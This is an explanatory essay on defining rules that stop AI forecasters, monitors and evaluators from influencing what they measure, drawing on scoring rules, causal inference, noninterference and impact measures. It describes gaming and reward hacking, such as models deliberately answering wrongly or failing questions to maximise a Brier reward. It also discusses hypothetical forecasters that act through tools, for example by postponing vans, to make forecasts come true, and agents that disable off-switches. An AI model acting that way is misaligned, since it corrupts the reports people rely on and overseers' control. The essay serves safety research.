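# How to forbid an AI system from influencing what it is asked to measure

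## What the rule is meant to prevent

A measuring system is an AI system whose task is to report on some feature of the world, called the quantity. A forecaster reports how likely a parcel is to arrive late, a monitor reports how warm a greenhouse is or whether a patient is getting worse, and an evaluator reports how good another AI model is. An instrument reading often stands in for the quantity but can differ from it, as when a thermometer shows the wrong temperature for the air in a greenhouse.

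People judge a measuring system by how well its reports match the world, but the system can produce a match either by reporting accurately or by changing the world to fit the report. For example, a system that forecasts a 95% chance of a late delivery gets the same score whether it modelled the traffic well or cancelled the van. People who rely on the forecast want a rule that lets the system model traffic but forbids it from cancelling the van. Such a rule is hard to state exactly because almost every report that somebody reads changes something, and some reports, such as storm warnings, are useful only because of the changes they cause.

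### Four failures

The familiar failure is a false report, in which the system gives a number that its own evidence does not support but leaves the quantity being measured and the instrument unchanged.

Instrument tampering changes a reading without changing the quantity being measured. French police have been investigating a possible case involving a person. On April 15, 2026, the recorded temperature at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that of anywhere else in Paris. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket had wagered on a daily high of 22 °C and collected $21,398, and that meteorologists then determined that the rise could not have been natural. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, the French weather service filed a complaint citing physical findings on one of its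 instruments. The use of a hairdryer remains an allegation. Whether heating the sensor would count as instrument tampering depends on the quantity named in the bet. It would if that quantity is the air temperature, but if the bet pays on whatever number the station records, heating the sensor changes the quantity itself.

Influence is a difference that the system's output or action makes to how likely the quantity's various values are. It can happen through the report, when people read it and act on it, or through some other action, such as an email, a purchase or a cancelled booking. A check for honesty misses both kinds of influence because the report may still match both the system's evidence and what then happened.

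### Five cases

Five invented cases cover most of the ground on which definitions of influence disagree.

- (a) A forecaster publishes a 70% chance that a certain bank will fail within the week. Without the forecast the chance would have been 5%. Depositors read it, queue to withdraw their money, and the chance really does become 70%.
- (b) A forecaster with access to a shipping firm's email and booking system predicts that a delivery will be late. It then writes to the depot and postpones the van.
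- (c) A system reports the air temperature in a greenhouse, and it also controls a lamp beside the thermometer. It has reported 30 °C, the air is at 22 °C, and it switches on the lamp until the thermometer shows 30.
- (d) A hospital alarm gives a patient an 80% chance of deteriorating within six hours. The figure is right for a patient whom nobody treats. Nurses come, change the treatment, and the patient recovers.
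- (e) An evaluator grades a language model's answers, and the developer trains the next model on those grades. The evaluator then grades the next model as well. If it overrates long answers, the next model writes longer ones and its marks go up.

The greenhouse system makes a false report and then tampers with the thermometer so that the reading matches it. The delivery forecaster acts through its tools, while the bank forecast, the hospital alarm and the evaluator exert influence through what they report. The bank forecast and the hospital alarm are hard to separate with a rule because both affect the measured quantity through people who believe the report. A rule against all such influence would also forbid the alarm. A rule that allows the alarm but forbids the bank forecast can't be based on accuracy, because the bank forecast turns out to be accurate and the alarm appears mistaken.

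The evaluator is a hard case for a different reason. Its grades affect a later model through a training run, rather than causing people who read its report to panic. The effect shows up months later, in a model that did not exist when the evaluator gave the grades.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal graph shows each variable as a dot, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the graph for the greenhouse, arrows run from the air and the lamp to the thermometer, and from the thermometer to the report. No arrow runs from the thermometer back to the air.

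The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes observing a variable from setting it externally. Suppose the air in the greenhouse is hot, at 30 °C, on one day in ten, and the thermometer is exact unless someone interferes with it. Without interference, a reading of 30 means the air is hot, so P(hot | reading = 30) is 1. But holding a lamp to the thermometer until it reads 30 gives no information about the air, so P(hot | do(reading = 30)) is still 0.1. In a causal diagram, setting a variable removes the arrows that lead into it and keeps those that lead out.

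The same notation can be used to define when a report has influence. Call the forecast F and the outcome Y. If the distribution of Y given do(F) is the same for every F, the forecast does not affect the outcome. If it varies with F, the forecast is performative, meaning that it changes the probability of what it is about. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call a forecast correct when F = P(Y | do(F)), which means that it matches the outcome distribution that results from issuing it. Such a forecast is a fixed point, and sometimes there is none. In their example, which is close to the hospital alarm, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads policy makers to impose distancing or start vaccinating, and cases then do not rise.

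The delivery forecaster shows a limit of this test. If the system postpones the van because it has already committed to a forecast of lateness, then setting a different forecast from outside would change the delivery through the system's email. But if the system decided on the postponement first and wrote the forecast to fit, setting a different forecast would leave the van just as late. An examiner who varied only the report would then miss the system's influence, and would need to vary the email as well.

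### Why predictable worlds pay better

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if reporting one's true probability maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does. The best-known example is the Brier score, −(x − p)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Doubling the Brier score and adding 1 gives the quadratic score, 1 − 2(x − p)², which ranks forecasts in the same order on a more readable scale. A forecaster who says 90% gets 0.98 if the event happens and −0.62 if it does not, while one who says 50% gets 0.50 either way.

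Now let the true chance be q. A little algebra gives the expected score as

1 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It vanishes only when p equals q, which is why the rule is strictly proper. The middle term does not contain the report at all. It depends on how uncertain the world is, and an honest forecaster bears it in full:

| True chance of the event | Expected score of an honest forecaster |
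|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.98 |

No report on a coin flip can have an expected score above 0.50. When the true chance is 90%, even a careless forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.74. So a system that can change the true chance gains more by doing so than it could by reporting more accurately. The delivery forecaster that turns an even chance into a 99% chance nearly doubles its expected score while reporting truthfully throughout.

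*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) states that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the underlying distribution is more extreme, and so reward influence towards the extremes. This is true of rules that treat the two outcomes alike, but a rule that treats them differently may give higher expected scores towards only one extreme. There is always at least one such extreme, because under any strictly proper rule the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the outcome's probability, meaning that its curve lies below the straight line joining its two ends.

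The theory of scoring rules mostly excludes this possibility by assumption. John McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes, in its fourth assumption as quoted by Boeken and colleagues, that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. The proof that honesty pays best is sound under that assumption, but it doesn't show what a forecaster will do when the assumption fails.

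Betting changes the direction of the incentive to influence events but doesn't remove it. A bettor earns most from an outcome that the market priced as unlikely, and *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes the resulting temptation to bet heavily on an improbable event and then make it happen. In the Paris affair, Engadget reports, Polymarket had put the chance of the airport passing a particular temperature below one percent. A prohibition on influence therefore has to cover both systems rewarded for agreement, which gain by making the world more predictable, and systems rewarded for beating the market, which gain by causing outcomes it priced as unlikely.

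### Forecasters that can act

An ordinary weather model cannot act on any of this. Newer AI forecasters are more capable, and many of them use tools.

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July about superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according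 to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

These systems take actions before they give a forecast. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes the general pattern as a loop: the language model takes an action, observes the result, updates its state and repeats until it commits to a probability. The actions can include retrieving documents, calling tools and delegating work. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ran four leading models through such a loop, with a web tool, for all 104 matches of the tournament. A web search can hardly change a football result, but the loop handles a call that sends an order to a depot in the same way as a call that looks something up.

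We don't yet know whether forecasters would use such a tool to improve their scores. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a forecasting agent with tools acted on outside events to make its own forecast come true. The incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since developers usually train forecasters on past events, which no report can alter. Hudson lists four ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search over possible reports and pick the one with the best expected score. Selection among many models, by competition or population-based training, might favour those that happen to influence outcomes. A model trained only on history might still pursue accuracy in a setting where it has evidence that it can affect the result. Finally, developers might one day build powerful models by a method other than gradient-based training.

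Some experiments come close to what the rule is meant to prevent. In Hudson's toy environment, predictors learned to steer a decision maker through their reports, and training them in zero-sum competition with one another could stop this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned language models on records of their own behaviour so that they would predict it better, and found that the training also changed the behaviour. The training thus influenced what the models were predicting, but this is not evidence that a model was trying to make its predictions come true. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

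The clearest result concerns the correctness of a model's own answers, which the model controls completely. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained small language models to answer questions and state their confidence. When they rewarded a three-billion-parameter model by the Brier score alone, its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 0.0003. The same model reached 0.954 when rewarded for correctness. A model can earn nearly the full Brier reward by giving a wrong answer with near-zero confidence, and a wrong answer is far easier to guarantee than a right one.

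Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve this problem. Tan and colleagues also tried a scheme that gave 1 point for a right answer but counted the Brier term double. Under this scheme, the model scores best by deliberately failing whenever its chance of being right is below one half. On a set of reading questions with some of the source passages removed, accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.53 on the easy questions and from 0.21 to 0.10 on the hard ones, which suggests that the model was choosing which questions to fail. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

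In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had foreseen the danger and proved that a correctness reward with a single Brier term avoids it. Under that reward, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises from 0 when the answer is certain to be wrong to 1 when it is certain to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this reward brought accuracy on the easy problems back to 0.953.

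The remedy works because the designer knows which outcome is good and can reward it. This is seldom possible when the system forecasts outside events. A bonus for punctual deliveries would give the delivery forecaster a reason to hurry the vans. The shipping firm might like that, but the forecaster would still be influencing what it forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses elections as its example of a prediction that alters its own outcome. In an election, a bonus for a particular result would give the forecaster a reason to prefer one candidate.

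## Influencing a quantity and bringing about an outcome

When no reward for the right outcome is available, the alternative is to prohibit influence outright. The strictest prohibition covers any difference the system makes to the quantity.

The test for a performative forecast extends to anything else the system puts out, such as an email or a booking. If X is the output and Y the quantity, X influences Y when there are two possible outputs, x₁ and x₂, for which

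P(Y | do(X = x₁)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x₂)).

The bank forecast meets this condition easily:

- P(failure | do(no forecast)) = 0.05
- P(failure | do(forecast of 70%)) = 0.70

The difference of 65 percentage points is the forecast's average causal effect. For a quantity that can take many values, the average causal effect compares only the means, so it misses other changes in the distribution, as Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying causal influences*. Suppose delivery vans take from 10 to 50 minutes, with a mean of 30, and a forecaster of delivery times rearranges the routes so that every van takes 30. The mean stays the same, but the forecasts become perfect. The definition above compares whole distributions, so it counts the rearrangement as influence.

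The result of the comparison can also depend on what else stays fixed. For example, two copies of a delivery forecaster might each send a 0 or a 1 to a depot that postpones the van whenever the digits differ. If the second copy picks its digit by tossing a fair coin, the van is late half the time whatever the first copy sends, so the first copy seems to have no influence. But once the second digit is fixed, the first copy's digit decides whether the van is late. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) uses a definition that handles this case by fixing the values of chosen other variables before comparing the distributions.

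### Noninterference

Researchers in computer security arrived at nearly the same idea while trying to define a leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does, using a certain set of commands, affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands w, delete the first group's commands from it, and run the shortened sequence. Every user u in the second group must see the same output as before:

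output to u after w = output to u after w without the first group's commands.

The equation has to hold for every possible sequence, including those that nobody is likely to type.

Tschantz and colleagues proved that a probabilistic version of this property is the absence of a causal effect. A system has interference exactly when the protected inputs can affect the distribution of the visible outputs while the remaining inputs stay fixed. They wanted to find out how websites use visitors' data, and one of their examples shows that the result can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Google might pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, which might then change what it sends to Google, so that the visitor sees different advertisements. In this example, Google alone has no interference, but Google and the advertiser together do. Similarly, the bank forecaster on its own only publishes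 a number, and its influence on the bank appears only when the test includes the depositors.

Tschantz and colleagues also proved that an analyst who can only feed inputs to a running system and record its outputs can never be certain that the system has interference, because a system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same record by coincidence. The analyst cannot be certain that interference is absent either. Repeated randomised trials can still give strong statistical evidence of an effect.

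Goguen and Meseguer deliberately did not require noninterference to be transitive. A policy could let the forecaster affect its readers and the readers affect the bank, but forbid the forecaster from affecting the bank. Such a policy is easy to write, but a useful forecaster may be unable to satisfy it.

### How much influence

These definitions don't distinguish large effects from small ones. A forecast that raises the chance of a bank failure from 5% to 70% counts the same as one that raises it from 5% to 5.001%, so a rule that tolerates small effects needs a way to measure how large an effect is.

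Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, propose one in bits. Roughly, one sets the report from outside, choosing each value as often as the system normally would, and then calculates how much the report reveals about the outcome. The formula is

I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [ p(y | do(x)) / p̄(y) ],

where p̄(y) is the average of p(y | do(x)) over the reports, weighted by p(x).

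If it rains on half the days and a weather forecaster is always right, its reports and the rain share one bit of information. The information flow from report to rain is still 0, because replacing the forecast with a coin toss would not change the weather. Suppose a delivery forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between announcing "late" and "on time", then arranges the delivery to match. It is also always right, but its information flow is 1 bit. The two forecasters would have the same average score despite their different information flows.

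For the bank, suppose the forecaster publishes its 70% forecast in half the weeks and nothing in the others. The average chance of failure is then 0.375. The inner sum is 0.31 bits for weeks with a forecast and 0.43 for weeks without, so the flow is their average, 0.37 bits. A milder forecast that raises the risk from 10% to 60%, published equally often, has a flow of 0.21 bits.

The measure depends on how often the system uses its influence. If the bank forecaster publishes only one week in a hundred, the flow falls to 0.02 bits, although each published forecast does just as much damage. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this factual influence from potential influence, the largest flow that any mixture of reports could produce. The bank forecaster's potential influence remains 0.37 bits however rarely it publishes. Janzing and colleagues prefer the factual measure, I(X → Y), partly because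 the effects of rare reports are hard to estimate from data. It seems the wrong choice for a prohibition, since a system could satisfy any limit on it by intervening rarely enough.

Another difficulty is that copies of a system can have influence together even when the measured influence of each copy is zero. Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of an arrow in a causal graph by cutting it, replacing the input it carried with random values that have the same frequencies, and computing how much the joint distribution changes. Suppose three copies of a forecaster always publish the same report, "safe" or "unsafe" with equal frequency, and a depositor follows the majority. If we cut one copy's arrow, the depositor still follows the other two, so that arrow has strength zero, as does each of the others. If we cut all three and replace each report with an independent random one, the depositor's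 behaviour no longer depends on the published reports, and the strength of the three arrows together is 1 bit.

There is no obvious way to divide that bit among the copies. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that the arrow-cutting measure satisfies the conditions Janzing and colleagues set for it but does not attribute shares of an effect to its causes. A limit on influence therefore has to apply to all the copies together, and someone has to decide which systems count as copies.

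### Seeing to it that

Ordinary prohibitions forbid people to bring something about, such as a fire or a bankruptcy, and seldom mention distributions. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the logical study of phrases like "bring about" to Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100, and finds that modern philosophers returned to it when they tried to analyse legal rights and duties. The best-known modern version is the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed and John Horty used to analyse obligation.

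Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018), in *Action theories*, explain how it works. Time is a tree in which each moment has one past and many possible futures, and a history is a complete path through the tree. At each moment an agent's choice rules out some histories, and the choices of other agents rule out more. In the version called deliberative stit, an agent sees to it that A if two conditions hold:

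- A is true on every history that the agent's choice leaves open, whatever the other agents do.
- A is false on at least one history that was open before the choice.

The second condition excludes anything that was already settled. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9* explains that without this condition, an agent could see to something that circumstances had made inevitable. For example, if a flood has closed the only road, the delivery forecaster can't see to it that the van is late.

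Write [s stit: A] for "the system sees to it that A", ¬ for "not" and O for "it ought to be that". A ban on making the van late is then

O ¬[s stit: late].

On Horty's account this is true if the system does not see to it that the van is late in any ideal history, meaning one where everyone meets their obligations. Moving the "not" inside the brackets gives O [s stit: ¬late], which would oblige the forecaster to guarantee that the van is on time, and so to control what it forecasts. A ban that protects the whole quantity needs a formula of the first kind for every value, or range of values, that the system might bring about.

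The formula specifies only the result, so it applies to a postponement by email, by telephone or through the booking system. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists invented to analyse what programs do, names actions directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* explains. In John-Jules Meyer's version, an action is forbidden when every way of carrying it out ends in a violation. A developer could check a ban on emails to depots by reading the outgoing mail, but the forecaster could still telephone them.

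Stit requires a guarantee, so it is much narrower than influence. A forecaster that raises a bank's risk of failure from 10% to 60% leaves open histories on which the bank survives, so it does not see to the failure. Stit also excludes influence through other people. In its models, agents choose independently, so any combination of their individual choices is possible. Herzig and colleagues show that one agent can then make another see to something only if that thing is already settled. The bank forecaster therefore cannot see to it that depositors see to a withdrawal.

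An older family, the logics of "bringing it about", does not make the independence assumption and can express that one agent makes another act. Logicians disagree about who is responsible for the result. Some follow the legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts personally. Others reject it, and Troquard has suggested that the two agents bring the result about together. Under the maxim, the bank forecaster might count as bringing about the failure, but only if its report made the depositors withdraw. A ban on bringing about the failure would still allow a report that only makes withdrawal more likely.

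A rule that forbids only guaranteeing an outcome also allows many small contributions to it. Suppose a hundred copies of a forecaster each raise the bank's risk of failure by half a percentage point, taking it from 10% to 60%. No single copy guarantees the failure. Applying the rule to the copies as a group doesn't help, because a 60% risk is still not a guarantee.

One possible repair is to weaken the guarantee. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) defines a probabilistic ability, which an agent has if some strategy available to it ensures the result with probability p. A rule could then forbid a system from seeing to it that the bank's chance of failure is 60%. But this brings back the strict definition of influence. If two outputs lead to different chances of failure, and nobody else's choices also alter the chance, then a system that chooses either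 output sees to a chance that was not already settled. The rule could instead allow changes of up to, for example, five percentage points, but each of the hundred copies would stay well below that limit.

### Actual causes

After a failure, an investigator usually wants to know what caused it on that occasion. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to answer this question. It is most useful in cases of preemption, where one cause acts before a backup that would have produced the same result.

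Suppose the booking system has a rule that postpones half-empty vans at ten o'clock, and the delivery forecaster postpones one at nine. The van is already off the schedule at ten, so the rule does nothing, and the delivery is late. If the forecaster had done nothing, the rule would have postponed the van and the delivery would have been just as late. The chance of lateness is 1 either way, so the forecaster had no influence on it. The forecaster also did not see to it that the delivery was late, because the rule already guaranteed that.

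Yet the forecaster's action made the van late. In Halpern's simplified version of the definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if changing the event, while keeping some other facts as they actually were, removes the outcome. The cause must also contain no superfluous parts. In this case, the automatic rule did nothing. If we keep that fact and remove the forecaster's postponement, the van arrives on time.

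Whether a prohibition should cover this case depends on its purpose. The forecaster did not change the quantity, since the van would have been late anyway, but its developer would surely want to know what it did. Actual causation also covers more than deliberate interference. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent that intentionally causes an outcome is also an actual cause of it in the agent's own model of the world.

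Actual causation is harder to apply when chance is involved. If the bank forecast never saves a bank, then about one in fourteen of the failures that follow it would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. An investigator can therefore estimate how often the forecast causes failures but cannot show that it caused a particular one. The question also arises only after the bank has failed, which is late for a rule meant to prevent the forecast from influencing the outcome.

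### The five cases compared

| Case | Does the system influence the quantity? | Does it see to the outcome? | Is it an actual cause of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank forecast | Yes | No, because depositors choose | Yes, in most weeks when the bank fails |
| Delivery forecast | Yes | Yes, if nobody can restore the booking | Yes |
| Greenhouse report | Barely, through the lamp's heat | No | No, only of the reading |
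| Hospital alarm | Yes | No, because nurses choose | Yes, if the patient would otherwise have got worse |
| Evaluator | Yes, for the next model | No, because the developer chooses | Yes, if fairer grades would have kept the answers shorter |

None of these notions distinguishes the bank forecast from the hospital alarm. Both systems influence the quantity, neither sees to it that the outcome occurs, and both are usually actual causes of what happens. A ban on bringing about an outcome would therefore allow the bank forecast as well as the alarm.

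Under the strict definition, the greenhouse system influences the air temperature, but for the wrong reason: its lamp warms the surrounding air very slightly. If the lamp gave off no stray heat, the system could still raise the reading by eight degrees without breaking a ban on influencing the air, so tampering with the instrument needs a separate prohibition.

Whether the evaluator influences the quantity it measures depends on which date the quantity refers to. Its grades cannot change the answers the present model has already given, but they do influence the next model's answers. If a rule forbids influencing "the quality of the model" without specifying a model or a date, it is unclear whether the evaluator may grade anything.

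### Influence without a published forecast

All of these systems except the greenhouse system could apparently avoid influencing what they measure by withholding their output. Experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) suggest that this isn't always enough.

Researchers adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1, and the second held $3 if the predictor had expected the participant to take it alone and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the choice, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only the second. In the first study, 41 of 100 people who were told that an AI system had predicted their choice took only the second box, compared with 26 of 100 who were told that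 a random wheel had determined the contents (p = 0.025).

Nobody saw a prediction before choosing, and there was no real predictor. The program in the first study assumed that everyone would take one box. An examiner who varied the content of the hidden prediction would have found no effect on people's choices. People changed their behaviour because they believed that a prediction existed.

The effect was larger in the second study, which had 601 participants. Only 15.3% took just one box with a random generator, compared with 45.0% with an AI, or 42.0% if they had first chatted with a language model posing as the predictor. The first study showed participants a robot whose eyes followed the cursor, which might have made the AI seem unusually perceptive, but the 45.0% came from a condition with no such display. The effect also occurs with human predictors. In hypothetical scenarios about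 job interviews, phone plans and freelance work, people made the one-box type of choice in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no prediction.

In a fourth study, Naito and Shirado had participants play five rounds and told them after each what the supposed AI had predicted. It always predicted one box for half the participants and two boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Much of the rise has a simpler explanation than the self-fulfilling prophecy to which Naito and Shirado compare it. When the supposed AI always predicted two boxes, the second box was always empty, so participants who took only that box earned nothing and had an obvious reason to start taking both.

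Participants in these experiments knew about the supposed prediction, and their payment depended on it, so the experiments do not show that a secret forecaster affects anyone. But a bank regulator that announced it was forecasting bank failures but would keep the results confidential might be in a similar position if depositors acted on the announcement. To rule out influence, the regulator would have to keep both the forecaster and its forecasts secret.

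### Why a useful system cannot obey a total ban

A forecaster that nobody knows about could satisfy a total ban, but it would also be of no use to anyone. The argument that usefulness and a total ban conflict rests on three premises:

1. A report is useful to someone only if different reports would sometimes lead that person to decide differently.
2. Those decisions affect the quantity.
3. No other effect of the report exactly cancels the effect that runs through the decisions.

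It follows that different reports lead to different distributions of the quantity, which is influence under the strict definition.

The arithmetic is simple when the decision is yes or no. Suppose nurses treat a certain kind of patient 90% of the time after an alarm of 80%, and 10% of the time after an alarm of 10%. Treated patients deteriorate in 20% of cases and untreated ones in 80%. The chance of deterioration is then 0.26 after the high alarm and 0.74 after the low one. The difference is the product of two numbers:

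(0.9 − 0.1) × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.48.

The first factor is the report's effect on the decision, which is nonzero by premise 1. The second is the decision's effect on the patient, which is nonzero by premise 2. Their product is therefore nonzero. Premise 3 is needed only when there are more than two possible decisions, or when the report also affects the quantity other than through the decision.

The first premise has an exception, since some people want to know things for their own sake. An astronomer may enjoy an accurate prediction of an eclipse without doing anything differently. But hospitals and shipping firms rarely buy forecasts for that reason.

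The second premise has more serious exceptions. A weather forecaster can be useful without influencing the rain, because people who hear the forecast take umbrellas, which don't affect the rain. The same may be true of a report whose only readers cannot affect what it describes. The argument therefore applies to systems like the hospital alarm, which people use in order to change what the system forecasts, but not to every useful forecaster. Every useful forecaster would violate a ban on influencing anything at all, because that ban would also cover effects such as people taking umbrellas.

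The third premise could fail only by coincidence or careful design. A forecaster might look for reports whose effects cancel, but the effects would have to cancel exactly for every report it could give, because any remaining difference is influence under the strict definition.

Computer security has had the same problem with noninterference. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) notes that a strict noninterference model prevents anyone from publishing a result computed from private data. An election office that treated every ballot as private could never announce the winner, because the announcement depends on the ballots. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) objects that noninterference is violated as soon as one party can detect any activity by another, no matter how harmless the information is or how it could be used. Practical security policies therefore forbid only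 particular flows of information.

The definition of influence creates a further obstacle for a measuring system. The system has influence whenever any two of its available outputs would lead to different distributions. The hospital alarm can report 80%, report 10% or stay silent, and nurses will respond differently in each case. The alarm therefore has influence whatever it does, and no choice of report would make it comply with a ban. For a prohibition to guide the system's behaviour, the rule has to name one of the available outputs as a baseline and measure influence relative to it.

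## Influence compared with what

Write b for the baseline, which may be one of the system's own outputs or a course of events without the system. An output x influences the quantity Y relative to b if

P(Y | do(x)) ≠ P(Y | do(b)).

Unlike the strict definition, this one tests a single output, and the system can comply by doing b if b is something it can do. Whether an output passes now depends on the baseline b. The bank forecast raises the chance of failure by 65 percentage points compared with silence, but not at all compared with a human analyst who would have published the same figure.

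Someone who says that a report "changed" an outcome could have any of these baselines in mind:

- The system says nothing this time and otherwise carries on.
- Nobody ever built the system.
- The system does nothing from this moment on.
- An ordinary human forecaster gives the report instead.
- The system gives a report drawn at random from those it usually gives.

If the system has another chance to speak, saying nothing this time is different from doing nothing from now on. A storm forecasting system that issues no forecast at six o'clock may still warn people at eight.

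### Baselines from the study of impact

The most exact definitions come from work on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI on. They imagine a start signal that has a tiny chance of failing on its way along a wire. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI maximises u − μR, where u is its score on the task, μ is the weight of the penalty, and

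R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Here V is a combination of values for a very long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A rule for a measuring system could use a much shorter list, since it protects only one quantity. The baseline is still awkward because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, if the AI stayed off, its designers would probably try to turn it on again.

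They also consider putting something in the AI's place, such as a person, a chatbot or a generator of random messages, which sends a message if the AI stays off. The penalty can then compare two worlds in which the same message O went out:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

This comparison leaves out the effect of the message and counts the effects of everything else the AI does. Suppose the delivery forecaster reports "late" and postpones the van, which makes lateness 99% likely. If a random generator had reported "late" and the van had not been postponed, the chance would have been 50%, so the penalty is 0.49. The bank forecast incurs no penalty if depositors would react the same way to the same figure from the generator. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message itself can still be very dangerous. But if the penalty includes the message and the stand-in is a person, the AI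 does best by imitating that person perfectly, which makes it no more useful than the person.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. The simplest is the starting state. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Under two of the three penalties tested, an agent penalized for departing from the starting state took the dish off the belt, so the customer could not eat it. A greenhouse monitor with the same baseline would have a reason to run a heater all night, because air that cools naturally also departs from its starting temperature.

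The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. It removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi but creates an incentive for the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under several of the penalties, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A hospital alarm under such a penalty would lower its penalty by sending a false all-clear once the patient had recovered.

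Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent pays for each effect once and gains nothing by undoing it. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve some other goal i. In this form the penalty can miss delayed effects. When an agent disables an off-switch that would have stopped it two steps later, the penalty is 1, although with the discount factor they used the full effect is 250. Their remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction after each option and compare the results. A rule for measuring systems needs something similar, since a bank run may start days after the forecast and the evaluator's effect appears only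 in the next model.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi and the vase problems, but it has other faults. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The baseline also removes the incentive to correct mistakes. If the delivery forecaster postpones a van at nine and could restore the booking at ten, doing nothing at ten leaves the van off the schedule, so restoring it counts as influence. Under the older inaction baseline, restoring it would return the world to its baseline state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that the field needed a new baseline that would discourage agents from undoing their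 task but let them undo its side effects.

Nobody seems to have found a baseline that works for every task. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) still described low impact as hard to formalise. Impact measures have since become parts of larger designs, and designers often choose the baseline themselves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes an extension of Turner and colleagues' penalty one of five ranked objectives for an agent that accepts correction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents and uses a designated cautious action, such as deferring or doing nothing, as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) returns to the baseline of a world without the agent, and calls the agent's performance detrimental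 if people end up worse off than they would have been in that world.

### A storm warning withheld

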